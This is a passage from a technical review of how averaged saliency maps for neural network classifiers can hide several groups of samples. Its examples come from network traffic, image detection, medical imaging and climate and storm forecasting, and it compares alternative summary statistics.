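The remedy for interference is a filter that the analyst operates by hand. She looks for a small square and clicks on it. A histogram opens and shows how the impact of that byte is distributed over the packets of the class. If it has two or more peaks, she marks the range around one of them. The program then discards all packets outside that range and computes a new aggregated map from the rest. For a chosen byte $j$ and a range from $l$ to $u$, the new map is

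$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} a_i^{(n)}, \qquad S = \{\,n : l \le a_j^{(n)} \le u\,\}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of packets that remain. The calculation covers every byte $i$, so a selection made at one byte changes the whole map. The new map has the same colours and square sizes as the old one, and the analyst can click on another small square and repeat the procedure, if necessary until a single packet is left. She can also mark squares as interesting or irrelevant along the way.

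In the six-feature example, feature 4 has the highest variance, and its histogram has one peak at −0.9 and another at 0.6. The filter then gives these maps:

| Packets selected | Share of class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Feature 4 near −0.9 | 40% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Feature 4 near 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
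| Feature 4 near 0.6, feature 2 near 0.9 | 40% | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Feature 4 near 0.6, feature 2 near 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

Selecting the peak at −0.9 isolates mode A. Selecting the peak at 0.6 leaves modes B and C mixed, and in the resulting map feature 3 looks no more important than feature 5. This first step removes the cancellation but not the dilution. A second selection, at feature 2, separates modes B and C.

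Cherepanov and colleagues use "interference" for both cancellation and dilution. They introduce it as cancellation, but their example, a header field that is irrelevant or missing in some packets of a class, is a case of dilution.

### The ICQ example

Cherepanov and colleagues demonstrate the filter on ICQ. Their histogram shows the raw impacts of one byte, which run from about −200 to about 600, with at most about 40 packets in a bar. The expert removes some of the maps and obtains a refined map for the class. Cherepanov and colleagues don't say which byte it is, how many packets she removed, or what those packets had in common. The example shows how to use the filter, but readers learn little about ICQ from it.

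The group's other papers suggest that the modes might be TCP and UDP packets. In the averages that Cherepanov and colleagues published in 2022, ICQ stood out at the port numbers and in the payload, and the class contained packets of both protocols. The researchers padded the UDP headers with zeros, which lines up the payloads but not the fields inside the headers. For instance, bytes 5 and 6 belong to the sequence number in a TCP header but hold the length in a UDP header. A network could well use such a byte for one protocol and not for the other.

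Port numbers could also divide the class. Cherepanov and colleagues analysed the dataset in 2026 and found that 56% of the ICQ packets had a combination of ports and protocol that occurred in no other application. The network could have identified those packets from the ports alone, but would have needed something else, perhaps the payload, for the remaining 44%. Both explanations are inferences, which one could check by using the filter to compare the packets under the different peaks.

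A map of a single mode does not show whether the model's reasons are good. In the 2023 scenario, the expert sees that the port numbers matter, concludes that the classifier is correct on this point and trusts it more. That trust looks too generous given the 2026 analysis. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of ports and protocol were unique to it, so a network can learn the ports of these particular recordings without learning anything about the content of the traffic.

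The same paper measured how much a convolutional network depended on such fields. With only the IP addresses masked, the network classified 93.6% of packets correctly. Also masking the ports and the TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers, without retraining, reduced its accuracy to 50.2%. A different type of model, given only the two port numbers and the sequence number, reached 93.3%. Retraining the convolutional network with all these fields masked raised its accuracy to 91.1%, so it could learn to classify most packets without them but had not done so while they were available.

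### Scattered maps for indoor positioning

The aggregated maps were much harder to read for UJIIndoorLoc, a public dataset for locating people inside buildings. Volunteers with Android phones recorded Wi-Fi signals in three buildings of Jaume I University in Spain. Each of the about 21,000 samples has 520 columns of signal strengths, one per access point, with a special value for access points the phone didn't detect. Each column refers to the same access point in every sample, so the samples share coordinates.

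Cherepanov and colleagues show the maps of three classes and consider the patterns too complex to interpret. The classes are distinguishable, but the features with a strong impact are scattered in each map without visible structure. The researchers suggest interference between several modes as a possible cause, but they did not test this and show no histogram or refined map for the dataset.

Their explanation is plausible, though what follows is an inference from how Wi-Fi works. They don't specify whether a class is a building, a floor or something smaller. If it is a floor, phones at opposite ends detect different access points, so the network has to recognise the same class from different columns. Suppose the floor has 20 areas that are equally common in the data, and each area has its own access point, with an impact of 0.9 there and zero elsewhere. The mean impact of each access point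 is then 0.045. The aggregated map would contain 20 faint marks spread over 520 squares, which seems much like the published maps. Phones also differ in the signal strength they report at the same spot, which could divide the class further.

The filter would be laborious to use in such a case. The histogram of each of those access points would have a large peak at zero, containing 95% of the samples, and a small one at 0.9. Selecting the small peak would isolate one area, but the other 19 would remain mixed in the large one. Cherepanov and colleagues still recommend the filter for these maps, but they concede that the problem is not simple and that an analyst's selections may not give the best result.

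The averaged map could also look scattered without interference. The filters of a one-dimensional convolutional network combine neighbouring columns. This makes sense for the bytes of a header, but access points with consecutive numbers may not be close to each other in the building. The network may therefore have learned arbitrary combinations of columns, and then even the map of a single sample would look scattered. Comparing a few single-sample maps with the average would help to decide, because interference is the likely cause if the single maps are simple and the average is not.

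### What the filter can miss

Each selection uses only one feature, so the filter works best when a single feature separates the modes clearly. Suppose two equally common modes differ by one standard deviation at each of 100 bytes, and the scatter at each byte is normally distributed and independent of the others. That difference is too small for any single byte's histogram to have two peaks. But across all 100 bytes, the mode maps are ten standard deviations apart, so a method that compares whole maps could separate them almost perfectly. Cherepanov and colleagues mention distances between whole maps as future research.

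The result also depends on which feature the analyst starts with. If the analyst of the six-feature example starts with feature 3 and selects its larger peak, at zero, she keeps modes A and B and gets the map (0.45, 0.45, 0, −0.15, 0.3, 0), in which feature 4 still looks weak. She would find all three modes if she continued, but she has no rule for when to stop. With 1,500 bytes and more than a dozen applications, an analyst can open only a small fraction of the histograms. The size of the squares narrows the search, but it doesn't help find rare modes, because they add little to the spread.

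As one aid, Cherepanov and colleagues propose calculating the correlation between the impacts of each pair of bytes and displaying the result with the same coloured squares. This would reveal bytes that switch on and off together, but 1,500 bytes form more than a million pairs.

The filter can also create groups where none exist. Suppose a byte's impacts follow a single bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst cuts the histogram at zero, the two halves have means of −0.8 and 0.8, and the standard deviation within each falls to 0.6. The byte's white square becomes a blue one and a red one, both larger, although the class contains no separate modes. The split also affects correlated bytes. If a second byte's impacts are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, its means in the two halves become −0.4 and 0.4. Evidence of separate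 modes therefore has to come from the histogram, as a dip between two peaks that is too deep to be chance, and not from a cleaner map after filtering.

When peaks overlap, a cut also puts some packets in the wrong group. For two equally large, normally distributed groups whose means are three standard deviations apart, a cut halfway between the means misplaces about 7% of each group. Narrower selections around the peaks reduce the errors but discard more packets.

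### Later work by the same group

The 2023 paper demonstrates the filter in the usage scenario but does not evaluate it with users. Cherepanov and colleagues planned to ask network experts whether the class-level maps are understandable, relevant to their work, easy to use and a good basis for action. Their earlier evidence from users comes from 2022 interviews with three network experts who had tried the tool that displays single packets. They later described the response as overwhelmingly positive, but an expert who finds the map of one packet intuitive may still misread a small white square in an average of thousands.

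In *Model-Aware Visual Analytics for Aligning Data Shift in Network Traffic Classification*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system with practitioners. The system combines summaries of each class with explanations of individual packets to help practitioners notice when new traffic differs from the training data. The evaluation was qualitative and covered how well the system helps people find such shifts and plan a response, not the separation of modes in an aggregated map.

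The group returned to aggregated maps in another 2026 paper, *Interactive analysis of global explanations using aggregated class activation maps for network data*. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* includes an illustration of class-level maps from that paper but no results from users. In the same article, Cherepanov and colleagues still leave the choice of aggregation to future research, and one option they want to compare is averaging only the most similar samples within a class.

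## Why the maps of one class form several groups

Cherepanov and colleagues suspected interference in their ICQ and Wi-Fi maps but did not find out what the groups had in common. Other researchers have traced such groups to the model or to the samples, and sometimes the groups appear only when maps from separately trained networks are compared.

### Nonlinear models

A linear model such as the spam filter has the same gradient for every sample, so the mean gradient map is also the map of each sample. A product of two features already behaves differently:

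$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = x_2$$

Here the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. If $x_2$ is 1 in half of the samples and −1 in the other half, the gradient for $x_1$ takes the same values and averages to zero, although changing $x_1$ by the same amount moves the output equally far in every sample.

The gradient forms two groups because $x_2$ has only two values. If $x_2$ varied evenly between −1 and 1, the mean gradient would still be zero, but the impact distribution would be flat. The maps differ because the model is nonlinear, but whether they form groups depends on the data.

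The saliency method matters too. Suppose the four combinations of 1 and −1 are equally common, and the class consists of the samples with a positive output:

| Sample | Gradient | Gradient times input | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Mean | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The gradient maps cancel, while the other two methods give both samples the same map. With a linear model, every sample has the same gradient map, but the contribution maps can differ. In the spam filter, an email with four uses of "free" and nothing else gets the contributions (8, 0, 0), and one with 16 exclamation marks and nothing else gets (0, 0, 8). If most spam were of these two kinds, the contribution maps would form two groups.

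Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, keep gradients from cancelling by averaging their outer products. The outer product of a gradient with itself is a table of each entry multiplied by every entry, including itself. For both samples above, every number in that table is 1, because the minus signs cancel within each product. The average therefore shows that both features matter and that their gradients have the same sign, but not whether that sign is positive or negative.

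Engineers face the same problem when they want to know which inputs of a simulation matter. In one method, they change a single input from many starting points and record how much the output changes. According to the documentation of Uranie, a software package from CEA, the French atomic energy commission, these changes can cancel when averaged, so an important input can have a low mean. An input with a purely linear effect produces the same change from every starting point, so a large spread in the changes indicates a nonlinear effect or an interaction with other inputs.

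Interactions can also flatten the average curve in a partial dependence plot, so *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed plotting each sample's curve separately. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) applies this plot to a model that predicts patients' risk from measurements such as the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram. When the slope went from rising to flat, the predicted risk changed differently from patient to patient, but from flat to the next category the curves were mostly parallel.

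The plot shows that the curves differ but not why. They may differ because an interaction affects some subgroups of patients, but *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* cautions that noise, overfitting or limited data can produce similar differences. When features are correlated, changing one while holding the others fixed can also create combinations that no real patient has. *RHALE* (2023) notes that these curves share this weakness with the average curve.

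### Different cues for the same class

A network may recognise one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails or bow. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses ships to illustrate how little an average can reveal. The heatmaps of single photographs highlight different parts of the ships, but their average is strongest in the centre of the image, probably just because most of the ships are there.

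The ship example is only an illustration, since Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report how many ships the network recognised by each part, or whether the maps of ships fell into separate groups. They did find four groups among the maps for horse photographs, by clustering the maps instead of averaging them.

The maps of ships could differ because the ships themselves differ. A sailing boat may have no wheelhouse, so its map would differ from a ferry's even if the network gave each part the same weight in every photograph. The maps could also differ because the network combines the parts nonlinearly. Suppose the sails in a photograph provide evidence of 0.9 and the bow provides 0.6. A network that adds the two values shows both parts in its map, but one that uses only the larger value has a gradient of zero for the bow, so the bow is missing from its map even though it is visible in the photograph.

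Covering the sails would distinguish these two networks. The score would fall by 0.9 in the network that adds, but only by 0.3 in the other, because the score would then depend on the bow.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also compare two classifiers that separate one species of iris from two others. The linear classifier uses the width of the sepals (the leaf-like parts below the petals) for every flower. The nonlinear classifier uses combinations of sepal width and length that vary from flower to flower. The researchers conclude that in a linear model a given feature has the same importance for every sample, which is true for gradient maps but not for contributions.

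### Pose and position

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises. The objects can be lined up by their boxes before averaging, which removes some of the blur. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) did this with a method called D-RISE. It hides random parts of a photograph, typically 5,000 times, and measures how well the detector still finds the object. A region gets a high score if the detector tends to succeed when that region is visible. D-RISE gives no negative scores, so its maps cannot cancel, but they can still be diluted or blurred.

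Petsiuk and colleagues used MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each category, they cropped the map of every object the detector had found to the object and some of its surroundings. They then normalised the crops, resized them to the category's average size and averaged them. For YOLOv3, one of their two detectors, they used about 40,000 photographs.

The average map for "giraffe" shows animals facing both left and right, because cropping lines up the boxes but not the poses. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the saliency of giraffes as spread evenly over the body, whereas for people the upper body stands out. Some of this evenness may come from averaging mirrored poses. Suppose the head has a score of 0.9 and the torso 0.6, and half of the animals face each way. In the average map, the head appears on both sides at 0.45, while the torso stays in the middle at 0.6 and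 so looks more important.

They also clustered the maps, and mirror-image maps fell into separate clusters. No cluster revealed a shortcut like the watermark in the horse photographs. The only groups they describe reflect which way an object faces, so an analyst who saw only the average would have missed little about what the detector relied on.

The average map for "sink" had high values above the box, which led Petsiuk and colleagues to realise that the people who labelled the photographs had not counted the tap as part of the sink. They infer that the detector had learned to use taps to find sinks. The tap also stands out in a map of a single photograph, which supports this inference.

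In a more controlled test, they added a coloured dot to one corner of the box around every fire hydrant and every stop sign, and trained a detector on these altered photographs. On unaltered photographs, its average precision for the two categories was 11% and 13% below its usual level, while its precision for other categories did not fall. This shows, without relying on saliency maps, that the detector had come to use the dots. The average maps of both categories had a conspicuous spot in the corner where the dots had been added.

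The dot and the tap were easy cases for averaging. The dot was in the same corner of every box, and taps are above most sinks, so after cropping they appeared in nearly the same place in most samples. Petsiuk and colleagues also knew where they had put the dots. The watermark in the horse photographs was rarer and its position varied, so averaging would have diluted and blurred it.

Even with the dots, the average did not describe every detection. In one test image, the detector found a real stop sign without relying on the dot, but the dot caused it to mistake a blue sign for a stop sign.

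### Left and right in the hip bone

Zou, Faisan and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled representations*, trained networks to determine a person's sex from the shape of the hip bone. They turned scans of 470 men and 282 women into meshes of about 5,000 points each. Each point marks the same anatomical spot in everyone, apart from matching errors, so blur from different positions was not the main problem. The saliency maps are absolute gradients, so they cannot cancel when averaged.

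The first network misclassified only 3 of the 752 people. Its mean map was still hard to interpret because the important points were scattered over the whole bone, not concentrated where men and women are known to differ. The maps of individual people also differed strongly. Zou and colleagues did not cluster them, so the maps may have formed modes or may have been noisy. They also could not reproduce the maps with another network of the same or a different architecture.

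Zou and colleagues gave a second network an easier task. Another model reconstructed each bone twice, once as male and once as female, and the network received the differences between the real bone and the two reconstructions. It classified everyone correctly, and its maps were more concentrated. The maps highlighted one side of the bone for women and the other side for men, so the researchers averaged them separately for each sex. Averaging all the maps together would have mixed the two sides, with a weight of 62.5% for the men's maps.

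In further tests with the same and other architectures, the sides could switch, so that the men's mean map highlighted the right side in one test and the left in another. Zou and colleagues do not report that the side varied among men within one test. Averaging over networks would therefore give a map with both sides highlighted for each sex, unlike the mean maps of the individual networks.

Symmetry is a plausible cause. If the left and right halves contain nearly the same information about sex, a network can learn to use either one. Zou and colleagues have a more general hypothesis, that the relevant features are correlated and scattered, so two networks can be equally accurate with different decision boundaries. In one experiment, they trained networks to handle incomplete bones, then cut away 70% of the mesh from one direction, such as the left, the right or the top. The networks still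 classified about 90% of people correctly, which suggests that the bone contains redundant information. This makes the hypothesis more likely, but doesn't show why the highlighted sides switched.

### Two kinds of El Niño

During El Niño, the surface of the tropical Pacific becomes unusually warm, and during La Niña, unusually cool. The strongest warming can be in the eastern or the central Pacific, and climate researchers treat these as two types of El Niño. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, trained a small network to distinguish El Niño from La Niña using monthly maps of sea-surface temperature. The network classified all 822 months correctly.

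The 337 saliency maps for El Niño were computed with a version of LRP that keeps only positive contributions, and each was divided by its own maximum before averaging. The mean map highlights the tropical Pacific, with a weaker area in the North Pacific. Single maps are more specific, with relevance concentrated in the east for an eastern event in 1998 and further west for a central event in 1987.

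To go beyond two examples, Toms and colleagues tracked relevance at one eastern and one central point on the equator from 1968 to 2011. They report that relevance shifted between the points according to the type of event. Earlier studies had assigned the types without these maps, so the grouping is not just a product of the saliency method. But two points are not enough to show whether the maps form two separate groups or a continuous range, and Toms and colleagues mention clustering only as a possibility.

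Averaging weakens the two patterns and blends them into one broad area. The difference between them may come mainly from the samples, since the warm water was in different places and the network could have processed it the same way each time.

Landt-Hayen, Rath and colleagues (2023), in *Fact or Artifact?*, found another kind of group when they repeated the task. Training with identical settings produced networks with two very different mean maps for El Niño. One map was concentrated on the Pacific region that defines El Niño, and the other highlighted none of it. They call these "two complementary modes" and attribute them to the random starting weights and the randomness of training. The modes are differences between networks, as in the hip-bone study, and are unrelated to the eastern and central types of event. They do not report how often each mode occurred.

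They infer that the second network identified El Niño from temperatures outside the tropical Pacific. The map alone is weak evidence for this, as another of their tests suggests. They created artificial images with two squares. The left square differed between the classes, while the right one was always the same, so it could not help tell them apart. A network of the same type, also trained without a penalty on its weights, classified every image correctly, yet 52% of the relevance on the two squares fell on the right one. With a penalty on the weights, all of it fell on the left one. To check the second El Niño network, one could replace the temperatures in the region it seemed to ignore and see whether its predictions changed.

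A bright area in a mean map can also be an artifact. Landt-Hayen and colleagues trained a recurrent network that received the temperature map column by column, and found the highest relevance in the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. The columns there contain few ocean points, so the relevance of a whole column was concentrated on those few. The bright area disappeared when they divided the ocean points into pieces of equal size.

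### Recent climate studies that split the average

Some climate studies now compute separate maps for known groups. *Distillation and Interpretability of Ensemble Forecasts of ENSO Phase using Entropic Learning* (2026) restricts each average to one type of event and one season, for example El Niño events between December and February. Researchers can then compare the warning signs of different events, but this method cannot reveal a group that nobody has thought of.

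Hui and colleagues compare the maps of a strong El Niño and a strong La Niña, taken from networks that forecast these events in a simulated Pacific. They look at the thermocline, the boundary between the warm upper ocean and the cold deep water. Ten months before the events, the thermocline parts of the two maps have a cosine similarity of −0.96. A value of −1 would mean exact opposites, so averaging the two parts would leave almost nothing.

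However, the method multiplies the input's deviation from the average state by a fixed matrix and scales the result to length one, so opposite deviations always produce opposite maps. The reversal therefore reflects the state of the ocean before the two events more than any difference in how the network processed them.

The maps also depend on how far ahead the network forecasts. Ten months before the El Niño event, the thermocline and ocean currents dominate the map. One month before, sea-surface temperature accounts for 89% of the map's squared strength. Hui and colleagues trained a separate network for each forecast interval, so an average over all intervals would mix different networks as well as different warning signs.

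Storms are harder to average because they move. Most heavy rain in western Norway comes from storms that cross the North Atlantic. In *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones as predictors*, Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski (2026) trained a network to predict this rain from wind and air pressure up to six days ahead. They argue that an averaged map can show at most that a network uses a plausible region, not whether a given prediction relied on the right storm. So they made an LRP map for each of 840 days of heavy rain at each of seven forecast intervals. In each map, they looked for connected patches of high relevance and checked whether the strongest lay within 500 km of a storm's centre.

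On the day of the rain, 93% of the maps had a matching storm. The share was 72% two days ahead and between 30% and 37% four to six days ahead, when many of the storms had not yet formed. Two days ahead, about 450 of the matching storms were over the eastern Atlantic and 50 were closer to Norway. From four days ahead, there were roughly 100 in each of these regions and 50 over the western Atlantic. A mean map for that interval would combine storms from all three regions with the majority of maps, which had no matching storm.

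The 93% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a storm is near Norway on most days of heavy rain, and a network that always used the same area off the coast would also get many matches. The shape of the relevance is more convincing. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues centred the maps on the storms, rotated them so that all the storms travelled in the same direction, and averaged them. In the averaged maps, the relevance of air pressure peaked at the centre of the storm, and the relevance of wind was highest about 500 km away, mostly ahead and to the right, where the wind is often strongest.

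They caution that this statistical match does not prove that the storms caused the predictions. They also do not show an ordinary average next to the storm-centred one, so the study does not measure how much an ordinary average would have hidden.

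## Summary statistics other than the mean

Averaging each type of event separately, as in the climate studies, requires knowing the types beforehand. When the groups are unknown, the simplest change is to keep all the maps together and replace the mean with another statistic. The table shows the results for the six-feature example, in which every packet relies on exactly one of features 1, 2 and 3, while feature 4 counts against the class in 40% of the packets and for it in the rest.

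| Statistic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Most frequent value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

### The median and the most frequent value

Cherepanov and colleagues offer the median as an alternative because a few extreme maps hardly affect it. For the same reason, it can hide a whole mode that contains less than half of the samples. Features 1, 2 and 3 are each decisive in some packets and zero in most, so all three have a median of zero. The median map matches no mode, and its distance from the nearest mode map is 0.90, the same as for the mean.

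The median can also change abruptly. If mode A made up 49% of the packets, the median map would still be the one in the table, but at 51% it would be the map of mode A, with 0.9 for feature 1 and −0.9 for feature 4. Two recordings of nearly the same traffic could therefore give very different maps.

Finding the most frequent value takes more work, because real impacts vary continuously and hardly any two are identical. Kernel density estimation places a small bump, usually a bell curve, on the impact of every sample and adds up the bumps:

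$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{Nh}\sum_{n=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{x - a^{(n)}}{h}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the shape of the bump and the bandwidth $h$ is its width. The most frequent value is the $x$ at which this curve is highest. The result depends on $h$. If $h$ is tiny, almost every sample has its own peak. For feature 4, with bell-shaped bumps, the peaks at −0.9 and 0.6 merge once $h$ exceeds about 0.61. At $h = 1$ the single remaining peak is near 0.15, where there are no packets.

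Statisticians have used this approach since the 1960s. *Estimation of the Global Mode of a Density* (Arias-Castro, Qiao and Zheng, 2021) studies an even simpler version that divides the range into equal bins and returns the fullest one. The paper proves that, with the right bin width, no method can improve on its error by more than a constant factor. The error still shrinks slowly. For a peak with a smoothly rounded top, it is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many samples, compared with four times as many for the mean. The proof also assumes that one peak is clearly the highest. When two peaks are equally high, which one the estimate returns depends on chance.

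Cherepanov and colleagues recommend the density peak for impact distributions with two or more peaks. This is an odd choice, because the density peak keeps one peak and discards the others. They also compute it separately for each feature, so it can combine values from different modes. In the example, the zero for feature 1 comes from modes B and C, the zero for feature 2 from A and C, and the zero for feature 3 from A and B. No packet belongs to all three pairs of modes, so no packet has zeros for all three features.

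One could instead look for the place where whole maps are densest. But for $n$ samples and $d$ features, Arias-Castro and colleagues' error rate becomes $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. With six features, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many samples, and with the 1,500 bytes of a packet it is infeasible. A less demanding option is the medoid, the map with the smallest average distance to all the others, which is at least the map of a real sample. In the example it comes from mode B, and an analyst who looked only at this map would learn nothing about A and C.

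### Absolute values and the maximum

The usual bar chart of SHAP values shows the mean absolute value, which puts feature 4 first with 0.72. This ranking is fair because only feature 4 has a strong impact in every packet. However, the mean absolute value doesn't show the direction of that impact, and it leaves feature 3 as diluted as before. The mean absolute values also add up to 1.92 instead of the average class score of 1.2.

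Averaging the positive and negative impacts separately partly solves this problem. For feature 4, the two averages are 0.36 and −0.36, which makes the cancellation visible. Summed over all features, the positive and negative averages still add up to the average score. The method requires only one extra map, but each map can still mix several modes.

The maximum prevents dilution. Features 1, 2 and 3 all get 0.9, which is their true impact wherever the model uses them. The map doesn't show that the model never uses them together, or that feature 3 matters in only a fifth of the packets. It would look the same if that share were 1%. The maximum also misses the −0.9 of feature 4, so an analyst needs the minimum as well.

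Noise is a bigger problem. If the impacts scatter around their mode maps with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest impact of the unused feature 6 among 1,000 packets is about 0.32, and it grows with the number of packets. A high percentile is more stable, but the 95th percentile misses modes that contain less than 5% of the samples. It is about 0.16 for feature 6 and 0.97 for feature 3. Power means, which some researchers use to combine scores over many prompts, lie between the mean absolute value and the maximum.

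### The probability-matched mean

Weather forecasters have a similar problem with blur. They run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run puts the heavy rain in a slightly different place. The mean of the runs then shows a wide area of moderate rain that none of them predicted. In 2001 Elizabeth Ebert proposed a correction, the probability-matched mean. Clark (2017), in *Generation of Ensemble Mean Precipitation Forecasts from Convection-Allowing Ensembles*, gives the recipe for $n$ forecasts:

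1. Average the forecasts at every grid point.
2. Rank the grid points by this average.
3. Pool the values of all forecasts, sort them, and keep every $n$th value.
4. Give the highest of these values to the grid point with the highest average, the second highest to the next, and so on.

The mean determines where the values go, and the individual forecasts determine how large they are. This method exactly recovers the shifted pattern (0.3, 0.9, 0.3), which averaging over three positions had flattened to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The three maps contain 0.9 three times, 0.3 six times and zero six times. Keeping every third value in descending order leaves 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0. Assigning these by rank to the positions in the mean gives (0, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3, 0), which is the original pattern in its middle position.

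The method helps much less with the six-feature example. Five packets in the right proportions (two from A, two from B and one from C) contain 30 values, and keeping every fifth leaves 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and three zeros. Features 1 and 2 tie for the highest mean, so they share the 0.9 and the 0.6. If both get the average of the two, the map is (0.75, 0.75, 0, 0, 0.3, 0). Feature 3 has disappeared, feature 4 is still zero, and the two features that never occur together now dominate. The method cannot separate modes because it ranks features by their mean, which cancellation and dilution have already distorted, and then assigns the largest values to the highest-ranked features.

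Clark found the same kind of transfer in rainfall forecasts for the United States. The probability-matched mean enlarged big areas of heavy rain and shrank or removed small ones. In one forecast from May 2015, it predicted more than an inch of rain over a larger part of the area around Nebraska than any of the ten individual forecasts did, so some of that rain must have come from elsewhere on the map. Clark then matched values only within 126 km of each grid point, which kept the rain closer to its location in the individual forecasts but raised the computing time from about 30 seconds to almost 30 minutes.

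Restoring an average's range of values doesn't restore its texture either. Surcel, Zawadzki and Yau (2013), in *On the filtering properties of ensemble averaging for storm-scale precipitation forecasts*, showed that the adjusted average has the same distribution of intensities as the individual forecasts but varies less at small scales. They attribute its better forecast scores to this smoothness.

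The ranking can come from a statistic other than the mean. *A method for probability matching based on the ensemble maximum* ranks the grid points by their highest value in any forecast, which typically gave better forecasts of rain of 5 mm per hour or more. In the six-feature example, ranking by the maximum would bring back feature 3 but drop features 4 and 5, because all the values above zero would go to features 1 to 3.

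### Probability-matched maps of storms

Lagerquist, McGovern and Gagne (2020), in *Using Machine Learning and Model Interpretation and Visualization Techniques*, applied the method to saliency maps. Their network uses radar images and a profile of the surrounding air to predict whether a storm will produce a tornado within an hour. They rotated every image so the storm moved to the right, which roughly aligned the storms. Then they computed gradient maps for the 100 tornado-producing storms with the highest predicted probabilities and combined them by probability matching.

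The combined map is strongest on the right rear flank, where meteorologists would expect a tornado. The gradients are highest at 2 km above the ground for rotation of the air and at 10 km for radar echo strength. Lagerquist and colleagues also compared the map with one from an untrained edge detector. After they rescaled both, only 20% of the values differed significantly, mostly at 2 km. Higher up, much of the map's shape may therefore reflect the storms' outlines more than anything the network learned.

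These 100 storms were probably an easy case, because the best predictions are for one type of storm, the strongly rotating supercell (Lagerquist, McGovern and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Learning on Three-Dimensional Multiscale Data for Next-Hour Tornado Prediction*). In the study with the saliency maps, Lagerquist and colleagues found that some neurons responded most to supercells and others to storms arranged in a line. They left separate saliency maps for each type to future work.

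The network's worst misses were more varied. Lagerquist and colleagues combined the radar images of 100 tornado-producing storms to which it had given very low probabilities, and the result looks like a single weak, elongated storm. When they examined the images one by one, they found that most of the storms were either weak ones that intensified quickly afterwards or, more often, part of a long line of storms.

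Haberlie, Ashley and Karpinski (2020), in *Mean Storms*, sorted 5,156 radar images of tornado-producing storms by hand into 2,330 lines, 2,453 single cells or clusters, and 373 tropical systems. The mean and the median of the images both lost the strong echoes, while the probability-matched mean closely reproduced the typical range of intensities. But the probability-matched mean of all the images still looks like a blend of a line and a cell, and the tropical systems, which make up 7% of the total, are barely visible. Erickson, McGovern and Hill (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms*, applied the same method to their network's inputs to compare the 25 storms it forecast best with the 25 it forecast worst.

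Haberlie and colleagues made more progress by splitting the images by total intensity. The composite of the weakest quarter resembled single cells, and that of the strongest quarter resembled lines of storms. Sorting by this one number was enough to separate the two main types because lines cover more of the image.

### Sorting the maps by a score

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, use a similar idea, which they call AggAtt, to judge saliency methods. They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid and compute a map for the class of the top left one. The map's localization score is the share of its positive impact that falls on that photograph. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its impact evenly scores 0.25.

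They sort the maps from the highest score to the lowest, cut the ranking after 2%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 98%, and average the maps within each of the six bins. The bins at the ends are narrow because most methods behaved consistently on most images and differed mainly at the extremes. The averages preserve the position of each photograph because the grid has the same layout in every image, but objects inside the photographs still blur.

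The sorted averages were most informative in a test where Rao and colleagues altered the network so that each photograph could affect only its own class score. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. Grad-CAM highlighted both corners, although the bottom right photograph could not have influenced the score. RISE, the predecessor of D-RISE, did well on about half of the images and gave noisy maps for the rest. A single average would have hidden this difference.

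In ordinary grids, the maps in the lowest bins highlighted other photographs with features resembling the target class. Rao and colleagues point out that the network may have used those features, so a low score does not prove that the map is wrong.

AggAtt can separate maps only if their scores differ. Suppose a network recognises some dogs by their ears and others by their coat. Both kinds of map lie entirely inside the right photograph and score 1, so AggAtt averages them together. The bin boundaries are also fixed in advance and may not fall between modes. In the six-feature example, ranking the packets by class score puts modes B and C first, with 1.8 each, followed by mode A with 0.3. The switch to mode A comes at 60% of the ranking, inside the bin from 50% to 95%. Feature 4 averages −0.57 in that bin, but no packet has that impact. The bins above it mix B and C because the two modes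 have the same score.

### Measures that warn of several modes

If no single number describes a distribution with several peaks, a second number could at least indicate that the peaks exist. Cherepanov and colleagues tried four measures of variability for the squares in their display: variance, standard deviation, entropy and the Gini coefficient. After rescaling the impacts to between 0 and 1, they chose entropy because its values were spread most evenly over the available range. This makes the squares easier to tell apart, but entropy detects modes poorly.

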